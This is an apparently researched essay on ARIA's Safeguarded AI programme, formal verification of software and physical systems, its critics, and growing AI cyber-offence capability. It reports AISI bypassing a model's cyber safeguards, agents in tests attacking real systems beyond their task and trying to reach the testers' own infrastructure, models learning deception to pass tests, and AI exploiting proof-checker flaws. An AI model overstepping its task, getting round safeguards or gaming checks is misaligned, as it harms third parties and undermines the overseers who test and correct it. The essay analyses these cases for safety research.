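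Ammann describes three ways the programme could have an effect. The direct one is through the verified systems that ARIA pays for, which users can compare with what they have now. Second, companies and researchers could keep using the open-source toolkit after the programme ends in 2027, and she expects the most important applications to come from them. Third, the programme could change what people who work on AI safety, engineering and standards believe is possible. A verified firewall or a cheaper proof tool is useful whether or not AI models are aligned. The third effect is closer to the original aim, since a convincing demonstration could also revive interest in gatekeepers if AI later proved untrustworthy.

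### Awards and results so far

ARIA opened its first cybersecurity call in May 2026. It offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "blue team" that would build and verify a system, and £2 million to £3 million for a "red team" that would attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* (2026).

By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Another round of applications, for blue teams, closed on 31 October. ARIA presents the eight projects as a test of whether AI can make this kind of cyber defence practical at scale, so the awards are not yet evidence that the method works.

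The tools for modelling physical systems are further behind. Dalrymple said in July that this part was still all theory, with nothing to try out, but was on schedule to produce some useful tools by the end of 2027. A long document setting out the mathematics was due in September, and programmers had begun work on Kolm, the proof database.

AI companies reported larger results that autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-overlooked bugs in the process. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that a Google DeepMind team had used AI agents to verify the code that encrypts messages in the chat app Signal. These results make it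 much more believable that proofs can protect software people actually use. They support the case for ARIA's own research less, because they came from other organizations.

### Why Dalrymple became less worried

ARIA's page now lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser. He has moved on to an approach he calls "alignment with awakening", which tries to make AI systems wise as well as capable, partly by training them more heavily on texts from the world's wisdom traditions. On The Cognitive Revolution, he put the probability of doom at less than 5 per cent, down from 70-something per cent in 2022.

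His earlier fears came largely from AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games and then beat a version that had studied many. He concluded that an AI could become extremely capable without picking up any human values. When language models arrived, he tested each new one to see if it was becoming wise, and up to OpenAI's o3 he thought they were not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, began to change his mind, and he thinks most models since then have continued to improve.

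Dalrymple's explanation is that models represent good and evil along something like a single direction, so training on one virtue strengthens the others. He draws this conclusion from research showing that a model trained to write insecure code may go on to praise Hitler when someone asks about politics. He thinks human writing pushes a model slightly towards good, and training it to judge its own answers by stated principles pushes it further. Training it only to pass tests pushes it the other way, because deception is sometimes the easiest way to pass. He adds that a company that overdoes such training ends up with a dishonest product that customers don't want.

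This view rests on a philosophical belief that some moral claims are true and that a sufficiently aware mind will come to recognise them. Dalrymple admits that his evidence consists largely of his own conversations with models and cannot be passed on to others, and he warns listeners not to be persuaded merely because he is. The warning is sensible, because a model that had learned only to sound wise might have given him much the same answers.

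The programme's host, Nathan Labenz, worried that future systems might do months of work on one instruction but betray the user once in a thousand times. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AI systems work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect at once. If the failures are independent, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is less than one in a trillion trillion. The chance rises to one in 1,000, or about once every three years, if the systems share a flaw and always fail together, a possibility Labenz also raised. Dalrymple thinks giving the systems different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using models from several companies would help further.

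### What he now wants the tools for

Dalrymple still sees a use for proofs. He believes that engineers could contain a superintelligent system and have it solve problems that have a single provably best answer, which would leave it no room to hide anything in the solution. He estimates that such tasks generate only 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thinks a gatekeeper would already need to be ready in order to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

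Dalrymple expects rogue AI to appear whatever anyone does, but he also expects aligned AI to be plentiful. He hopes the aligned systems will form a coalition to defend everyone else, and he thinks it will be strong "only if they can actually prove things to each other". Proof certificates would let them do that without having to trust one another. The coalition would use the tools to write verified operating systems for phones and computers, and to design factories that provably make only protective equipment such as masks. He concedes that he has no good account of how the coalition would start.

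The toolkit's value for training AI models now looks less certain than it did in 2025, when he suggested that AI companies could use it because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. In July 2026 he advised companies to stop rewarding models for passing automatic checks. He allowed that proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, might be an acceptable exception for present models, but he expected more capable ones to find loopholes, such as proving a statement subtly different from the one intended.

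### The payoff still depends on alignment

Dalrymple's new argument depends on alignment going fairly well. Aligned AI systems would be the main users of his tools, and if alignment is hard, there may be too few of them to form a coalition. This almost reverses the original case for the research, which was that proofs mattered because nobody could trust the AI.

Ammann's version depends less on alignment, because her programme is meant to work without blind trust in the AI that writes the proofs. But she acknowledges that how much AI helps people will depend on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof checker can't detect that a specification leaves out something important. An aligned AI could point out the omission, but people would have to examine every line themselves if the AI were misaligned, because it could have caused the omission. If alignment is easy, verified software should therefore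 take less work to produce, though fewer AI systems will be attacking it.

If alignment is hard, resilience only partly replaces a gatekeeper. Verified pump controls would shut out a rogue AI that attacked the program directly, but they wouldn't stop it from persuading an engineer to let it in. ARIA changed its aim partly because it no longer expected countries to agree on gatekeepers in time, and that reason doesn't show that secure software can do what a gatekeeper would.

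If alignment is easy, the benefit depends on which harms count. Dalrymple splits his remaining 5 per cent roughly equally among five dangers. One is that he is wrong about AI becoming wise. The others are a biological attack, a military strike with AI weapons, a war between two powerful coalitions, and an economy in which solar farms take over the land people need to grow food. Cyberattacks are not on the list. He thinks they will probably do much more damage over the next couple of years, but he doesn't expect them to threaten human survival. Someone who wants to prevent blackouts and hospital shutdowns therefore has a more direct reason to support verified software than someone who cares only about extinction.

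## The view that verified software is useful but guarantees about the physical world are not

The most impressive recent proofs, those for open-source libraries and for Signal, are about code. Some critics welcome verified software but doubt that anyone can prove much about what an AI system will do to a power grid or a patient, because somebody would first have to write down how the grid or the patient behaves. This doubt doesn't depend on the AI's motives, so if the critics are right, the world-model half of guaranteed-safe AI research is a poor investment even if alignment turns out to be hard.

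### Dickson's case against proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson set out this view in detail in a 2024 critique of the papers by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. He first notes that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash, or a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even without AI, so he thinks some would already exist if they were remotely practical. Structural engineers do build formal models of bridges, but they treat the results as estimates.

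The inference is reasonable, but recent proofs for open-source libraries suggest that it is weaker where the only obstacle was labour. Dickson therefore has to point to obstacles that cheaper labour would not remove.

Dickson's example of what proofs can do is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about whether a transistor might burn out on the way down. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. If both figures are right, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50 per cent to about 40. That improvement is well worth having on an expensive spacecraft, but it is far from guaranteeing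 a safe landing.

Dickson thinks the other 80 per cent is hard to reach because a proof needs a complete set of rules to work from. A computer program has one, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing similar at the scale of a city street or a human body. Developers of self-driving cars have spent heavily on formal methods and can prove properties of the simplified model inside the car, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson expects only guarantees about approximations of the world over short periods.

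Even with a perfect set of rules, predicting a physical system also requires measuring its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need over a million petabytes, and people had to correct the mapping software's errors by hand. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues deal with starting conditions in a footnote, even though collecting such data is often the most expensive part of building a model.

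He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. He accepts that it will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the hard part is modelling and measurement, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. An AGI that only matches those experts would add more hours of the same work. He argues that only a superintelligence might overcome the obstacles, and by then it would be too late to use the method against the dangers it was meant for. His view that proofs would improve while modelling and measurement remained hard has held up well, because the big advances since 2024 have been in proofs about code. His claim that human-level AI wouldn't be enough is less secure, because such an AI might supply millions more hours of expert work, although reasoning can't replace missing measurements.

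Dickson's last argument is that it is hard to confirm that a machine matches its safety proof, even when the proof is valid. Someone who buys a synthesiser can check the proof's mathematics, but cannot easily check that the machine is wired as the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Someone would have to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it. The problem is worse for a chatbot reached over the internet, because the user has nothing to inspect.

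A weakness throughout Dickson's critique is that he takes the goal to be a failure rate of zero. He finds it much less interesting to estimate that a synthesiser makes something dangerous 1 per cent of the time. But Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and a well-founded limit of one in a million would interest almost everyone. A defender of their paper complained in the comments that Dickson argued mainly against the more extreme claims and then assumed the other proposals were much the same. Even so, a probability limit also needs a model, and most of his objections apply to the model.

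### Hatfield-Dodds on where the difficulty goes

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who comes from software testing, reaches a similar conclusion. He has maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to check programs by trying large numbers of random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, given in a personal capacity, he said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

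Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four layers: the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. A proof can connect the first three. Dalrymple and colleagues turn the gap between the program and reality into a question about the world model, but Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather that person spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

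Dalrymple and colleagues reply that writing the model down exposes its assumptions. That seems fair for a cooling system or a power line, where few quantities matter. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, where most of the work would go into deciding what to include in the model.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Some researchers simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he considers their conclusions irrelevant to the real program. The objection about size is a reason to doubt that we can prove things about a language model directly. It matters less for Dalrymple's gatekeeper, where the proof is about a controller that the AI has produced, which can be tiny.

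He broadly favours the remaining proposal, to have AI write verified software, but denies that it could replace work on AI safety. He argues that hand-written or verified programs will not beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and will have to deal with their risks. He also does not think society can stay safe by building only tools, because a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, carries out the answer and asks again.

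This last objection, that verified software is a poor substitute for alignment work, is much weaker if alignment turns out easy. If training has already produced well-behaved systems, much less alignment work remains, and verified software is as useful as before. The objection about world models doesn't weaken in the same way, because an assumption about a virus can be false even if the AI making it is honest.

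### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Both critics use the example of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA to order and that someone could use to make the genome of a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds interprets Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that the machine should prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. He describes this as a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that biologists do not know what all human DNA does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

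Dickson argues that such a proof would require predicting exactly how a new virus affects people, which would mean simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell with two billion atoms, and they chose an artificially simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone could also cause harm without a virus, by inserting a sequence directly into human cells.

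The defender who objected to Dickson's reading pointed to the easier version in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which covers only *certain* pathogens. Suppose the machine must refuse any order that matches an entry on a list. Orders and entries are both strings of letters, so the specification is about text and the proof needs no biology. The proof would show that no matching order gets past the check, however oddly it is formatted. It would not help against a pathogen missing from the list, and the buyer would still need some assurance that the machine runs the verified program.

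An intermediate specification could also limit a machine to making sequences that experts have already approved. This would exclude unknown pathogens without simulating people. It would also block most new research, so using caution in place of knowledge in a world model makes the machine less useful.

Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing different conclusions. In his view, the poor record of formal methods reflects a time when attackers were weaker and proofs took more work, and both conditions are changing. He also thinks critics are wrong to focus on the impossibility of verifying arbitrary programs, because engineers can design a system from the start so that its safety is easy to prove.

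Omohundro also rejects the claim that physics lacks complete rules. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience, up to energies about ten billion times those of a chemical bond. Each branch of engineering has its own higher-level models and design rules, which experiments connect to the fundamental laws. Researchers have begun to write some of these models in Lean.

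Some readers were not persuaded. One argued that physicists get from the basic laws to the behavior of everyday materials by using approximations that work only locally, which they choose with the help of experiments. This reader said that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the different forms of ice. Another reader defended Omohundro's physics at length but added that he probably shared the doubts about formal verification.

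Omohundro's best point, about design, applies to only half of the synthesiser problem. Engineers can design the machine to be easy to verify, but the human body wasn't designed that way. A commenter made the same distinction about software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database would require knowing every bug in every database it might contact. Proving how a sequence affects people resembles the database problem, but in a field where the rules are much less clear.

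When pressed, Omohundro described his aim as protecting infrastructure from attack by AI, with proofs that a specified class of attackers cannot break specified safety rules. That is close to the programme Dickson says he would support, though the two still differ on how much hardware and how many sensors and institutions such proofs could eventually cover.

For the synthesiser, then, the critics are right about the ambitious version, but the defenders are right about the list version. The list version would still be useful if alignment turned out easy, because someone with bad intentions could place an order even if no AI were misaligned. Much of the protection would come from simply having the check, and the proof would add confidence that nobody can get around it.

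### A guarantee for one small system

Many systems are harder to model than a program but easier to model than a human body, because only a few quantities matter. Control engineers already write models of these systems, so a proof certificate for the controller is achievable.

Take a refrigerated store for vaccines, and let x be the number of degrees by which its temperature differs from the target. Every hour the cooling system removes a fifth of the difference. Open doors, warm deliveries and the weather then add a disturbance w, which engineers have measured and believe never exceeds 0.1 degrees in either direction:

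x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If the difference is at most 0.5 degrees now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 degrees an hour later. The same calculation applies to every later hour, so the limit holds for as long as the store operates. This is about the simplest example of a barrier certificate, which marks a boundary that a system cannot cross from the inside.

A test could easily miss how close the store can come to that boundary. If the disturbances were independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the difference would typically be around 0.1 degrees, and an engineer who simulated months of operation would almost never see it reach 0.4. But a hot day that pushes the temperature up by the full 0.1 every hour would raise the difference from zero to above 0.4 in eight hours. The proof covers such a day even if nobody thought to test for it.

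If the engineers were wrong and a disturbance can reach 0.2 degrees, a store that is 0.5 degrees too warm can be 0.6 degrees too warm an hour later. The arithmetic in the original proof is still correct, but the guarantee no longer holds. The smallest limit the cooling system can preserve is now 1.0 degrees, because 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.0. In this model that limit is always five times the largest disturbance, so an error of 0.1 degrees in measuring the disturbance puts the guaranteed limit off by 0.5 degrees.

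Operators can watch for such errors. Here a monitor can calculate each disturbance from two successive readings. If the difference goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the disturbance was 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the model is wrong. The alarm comes after the temperature has left the safe range, but it is still useful if the vaccines can tolerate a full degree for a while and a backup cooler can start in time. This is why Ammann wants certificates that cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

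The example partly supports both sides. The critics are wrong if they mean that every guarantee about a physical system requires a complete theory of the physics, because this one requires only a thermometer and some records. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved, since nearly all the remaining doubt is about the figure 0.1, and the proof can't reduce that doubt.

### What the physical projects have produced

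ARIA funded several teams to look for uses of this approach in real industries, and the grid project, SAGEflex, has published the clearest numbers. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, and aimed to coordinate home batteries, heat pumps and electric cars so that they help balance the grid. Operators can't direct millions of such devices centrally. They could give each device an AI controller that learns to cooperate with the others, but according to the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, industry has not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The researchers set out to supply rigorous specifications.

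PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists two main outputs. In the first, *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test electricity network. Each home had one device, controlled by a very small neural network with fewer than 200 parameters, based on the dimensions given in the paper. The controllers did not communicate. During training, a program solved the power flow equations for the electricity network, calculated how each home's choices affected the voltages, and penalised choices that pushed a voltage out of range.

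Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than the closest rival method. On 31 days of January data held out of training, the controllers ran the homes for about 12 per cent less than a naive baseline in which batteries sit idle, heat pumps hold a fixed temperature and generators always run at full power. A sensible operator would not run the homes that way, so the saving over current practice is probably smaller. The method did, however, have the lowest cost of the learning methods the researchers tested.

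The voltage results are more relevant to guarantees. Voltage should stay within 5 per cent of its nominal value. On one test day, controllers that had learned only from prices let it rise to 8.6 per cent above nominal. Controllers that had also learned from the network equations kept the peak to just under 6 per cent, removing about three quarters of the excess, and that day's costs rose from $4,452 to $4,724. But voltage still exceeded the limit on all three phases of the supply, including one that had stayed just inside it under the price-only controllers.

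Zhou and colleagues made good use of a formal model of the grid but offered no proof. A gatekeeper with the 5 per cent limit as its specification would have rejected their controllers. Each network is small enough that Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size hardly applies. But a proof would have to cover a thousand of them at once, acting through the same wires, which may be a harder problem than the size of each.

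The project's second output concerns data centres, which can help steady the grid's frequency by briefly cutting the power their chips use. Oxford University Innovation, which is selling licences for technology of this kind, claims in its licensing notice that a one-gigawatt data centre in Great Britain could earn £17 million a year from it, with a computing delay of 0.08 per cent.

The supply-chain project, SAILS, has so far mostly produced groundwork. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, by HASH, the start-up leading the project, reports that in 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 people who manage medicine supply chains at more than 40 companies. The team also turned common processes into mathematical models with help from the University of Oxford, created synthetic data to test the models on, and looked for companies willing to run pilots. The list of the year's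 work doesn't include a comparison with the decisions planners make now.

In a post on Ink & Switch's notebook for the programme, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH describes what a guarantee might look like. Suppose a vaccine shipment is late and its container is warming up. The AI can send it on, put it in cold storage, reroute it or replace it with stock from elsewhere, and it tries to keep waste, delay and cost low. It must never do certain things, such as deliver a batch that has failed its quality check or take stock from a more urgent destination to supply a less urgent one. A certificate would show that the probability of the AI breaking these rules is at most some small stated value.

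The team models such cases with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens stand for batches or trucks and move between places such as "warehouse" and "quarantine" when events occur. In the version HASH uses, a token can also carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the temperature of a batch. People can run the model as a simulation or analyse it to check whether any sequence of events leads to a forbidden state. HASH has released Petrinaut, an open-source library for this, and uses it in its own product.

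Some of Vilkinsons's rules are easy to check because they depend on records that the company keeps. But checking the rule against increasing the risk that a batch gets too warm requires reliable probabilities for weather, customs delays and equipment failures. The most dangerous cases combine several of these in ways that past data rarely show. He presents such combinations as the main reason to want a proof, but the model's numbers are likely to be least accurate for them.

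The clinical-trials project has the least public output. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs trials, announced that ARIA would fund it and Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford to build safe and reliable AI for trial design. The project does not seem to have published results yet.

ARIA decided to concentrate on cybersecurity before most of this work was finished. It cancelled the planned second call for physical applications, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. Its current call for proposals covers only cybersecurity. ARIA had other reasons for the decision, so it doesn't confirm the critics' view of physical models. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027.

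But the original aim was to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. So far, the grid project has outperformed a weak baseline in simulation, and none of the three projects has published a certificate for a controller operating in a real industry. The critics' prediction has held, though ARIA has not yet tested it very hard.

### Whether the models would pay for themselves

If alignment turns out to be easy, nobody needs a model of the grid to keep a scheming AI in check, so the model has to be worth building as ordinary engineering. Parts of it clearly can be. Grid operators have relied on power-flow models for decades, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests those equations helped a learning system find cheaper and safer ways to run a network without any formal proof.

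Supply chains offer more room for improvement because so little about them is written down. HASH found that planners at large companies still join their systems together with spreadsheets, and that much of the reasoning behind decisions exists only in experts' heads. A model that records this reasoning would be useful when an expert leaves, and people could test a plan on it before a port closes. Vilkinsons cites an estimate that refrigeration failures waste €4 billion of vaccines a year in Europe. If better models prevented 1 per cent of that waste, they would save €40 million a year, and two years of savings would exceed the cost of ARIA's whole £59 million programme. But companies might get the same saving from better thermometers, and the estimate doesn't show how much waste a model could prevent.

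The value of adding a proof to such a model depends on how people would use the controller. If an experienced planner reviews each recommendation, a good simulation may be enough. A proof is more useful when the controller acts faster than people can follow, when a rare failure is very expensive, and when engineers can measure the disturbances well. Grid voltage control fits these conditions fairly closely. Easy alignment wouldn't remove the need for a proof, because the problem in the Oxford simulation was that the controllers had learned a policy that was slightly wrong for some conditions, not that they were disobedient. A guarantee would presumably make them more conservative and so reduce the 12 per cent saving, but nobody has published by how much.

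Dickson himself expects self-driving cars to become safer, saving thousands of lives a year, partly because they will check proofs about their own approximate models of the road as they drive. He would not call these proofs a guarantee that the car won't crash, but they are proofs about a world model, and their value does not depend on whether alignment is hard.

Scientific models are a weaker case for proof, but perhaps a better one for modelling without proof. The consistency checks that Ammann plans could catch an epidemic model that uses one contact rate to predict infections and another to predict the effect of closing schools. They could not establish which rate is right. Scientists would welcome the help however hard alignment turns out to be, but much of it would come from writing the assumptions in a common language, which they could do without proving anything about an AI.

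## How much harm verified software would prevent if AI systems behave well

Both sides in the dispute over physical models accept that proofs about software can work. With well-behaved AI systems, those proofs would prevent much harm only if capable attackers remained, verified software kept them out, and cheaper measures were not enough.

### Why attacks continue when models are aligned

An aligned model can still help an attacker, because a request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Developers' safeguards against suspicious requests can also fail. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its researchers developed a method in six hours that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI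 could not confirm that the final version worked.

Attackers who download a model can avoid most safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers then asked again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

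Attackers recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is unclear how much the AI added to what skilled attackers could have done without it.

### How capable AI attackers have become

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation that no model had completed before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80 per cent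 reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, but AISI has only six tasks long enough to test such models properly.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

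AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was defending the network. The network was also small, had no cloud services and lacked some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, anyone will be able to download one with similar skills starting sometime between January and April 2027.

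The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular describes three of the previously unknown flaws it found. Two were memory errors, one in a widely used database and the other in a browser component. The third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. A memory-safe programming language, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, would have prevented the first two but probably not the third. A proof that the phone enforces its permissions could have ruled out the third.

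### When agents that mostly behave overstep

Some attacks happen without a malicious user. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people and systems outside their task during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) notes that this happened in a small number of runs and that other organisations had similar incidents. The Decoder describes another case, in which a configuration mistake made a task impossible and a model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. AISI said the attempt might have worked if those systems had been less secure. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test.

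We can't infer much from these cases about how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the agents to hack something. But they show why weak infrastructure matters even if misbehaviour is rare. An agent that oversteps in one run in 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million runs, and the damage depends on how secure the systems it encounters are. AISI responded with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. None of these measures requires a formal proof, so the incidents are a stronger argument for better security in general than for verified software.

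### Attacks on verified drones and helicopters

The best evidence that verified software withstands attack comes from HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid researchers to rebuild the software of existing vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a professional red team tested the vehicles before and after the rebuild. At the start, the team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. In one test, it took over a quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer.

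The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the software never uses memory incorrectly, ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team, which again had the source code but could attack only by wireless, spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

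The comparison does not isolate the effect of proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so adding credentials would have helped even without proofs. The researchers also rewrote much of the software in Ivory, a language they had designed to produce memory-safe code. Part of the success therefore came from using a memory-safe language, which is the main alternative to verification.

The second phase is better evidence for the value of proof. The researchers ran an unverified camera program on Linux, on the same onboard computer as the verified code. Only seL4 kept the two apart. It is a small verified kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use what. The red team received full administrator control of the Linux side. It wrecked the camera program, even during a flight, but could not get out of the Linux side or disturb the flying.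 It could not break in from outside either. The researchers set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter within a permitted area. It worked even when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera came with it preinstalled. The monitor was in effect a small gatekeeper, though it presumably still relied on the sensors that report the helicopter's position.

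Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that commercial kernels with a design similar to seL4's have had critical vulnerabilities, though a good kernel without a proof might also have held. Heiser's university group created seL4, so he has an interest in its success, but the proofs are public. They show that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C do what its specification requires, and that a kernel meeting this specification can keep programs from reading each other's secrets, corrupting each other's data or using up each other's resources. A separate check shows that the compiled program matches the C code. As a result, the usual memory errors cannot occur in the kernel.

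The proofs still assume, among other things, that the hardware, a small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. They cover only a single processor core and do not rule out timing leaks, in which the time one program takes reveals information to another. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work on timing leaks and on a long-standing gap between proofs about the kernel and proofs about the programs that run on it.

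In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to hijack a drone running the seL4 kernel, and nobody succeeded. The carmaker NIO now uses the kernel in mass-produced electric cars. The attackers in the HACMS and DEF CON tests were people, and an AI might search faster and longer for attacks that the proof doesn't rule out.

### Bugs found around verified programs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a small experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher had a Claude-based agent attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up. After more than 105 million automated tests, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

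It did find two bugs outside the proof. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, which was part of the trusted base. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the runtime's size calculation wrapped round, like the sum in the faulty midpoint routine, and it set aside far too little. The other was in lean-zip's unverified code for opening archive files, which could crash if a file's stated size was wrong.

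The clean result for the verified code may be due as much to Lean, the language it was written in, as to the theorems proved about it. One of the main theorems states that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. That covers ordinary use, but it doesn't directly cover a malicious file that no legitimate compressor produced. Claude's own assessment credited Lean's type system, a set of rules the language applies to all code, with removing whole classes of error.

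Earlier research found the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe how testers in 2011 found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert, a verified compiler. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The testers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in the verified part without finding the kind of mistake they had found in every other compiler.

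Even if a program's proof is complete, an error in the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, can make the program behave differently from what was proved. In November 2025, members of the Lean community discussed a bug in Lean's compiler that gave the wrong result for zero minus a number (Lean community, 2025). The proofs about the source code were still valid. seL4 avoids this danger because its proofs extend to the compiled program.

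Even Lean's proof checker failed in July 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that someone published an apparent solution to the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted the proof because of a flaw that also made it possible to prove that 0 equals 1. An independently written checker accepted the false proof too, even though the Lean project relies on disagreements between independent checkers to expose errors that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026).

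Developers traced the flaw within three days and had a fix a day later. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are very good at exploiting flaws in checkers. An attacker had to run hostile code inside Lean to exploit this flaw, so it is unlikely to have affected honest work. If alignment is easy, an AI that writes proofs for its user has no reason to cheat the checker. A dishonest software supplier still has a reason to cheat, and could ask an obedient AI to help, so buyers who rely on a supplier's proof would need to recheck it with a corrected version of Lean.

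In all of these cases, the bug was in an unverified part or in something the proof assumed. Verification seems to prevent the bugs it is meant to prevent, but the obvious places to attack are then the unverified parts and the proof's assumptions.

### Ways in that need no software flaw

In the Zero Energy test, AISI accidentally misconfigured the network's router. This let the models reach protected internal services directly, when they were supposed to have to break into the outer machines first. Verified router software would still have applied the wrong settings. A proof about the whole network could have caught the mistake, but only if somebody had specified which machines should be able to reach which services.

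Anjana Rajan, a former White House official who led policy on formal methods, writes in her abstract for the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* that a system can remain unpredictable as a whole even when each component behaves exactly as proved. HACMS handled this by proving properties of a whole vehicle. Proving properties of a whole system is easier for a drone than for a company with thousands of laptops and decades of old software.

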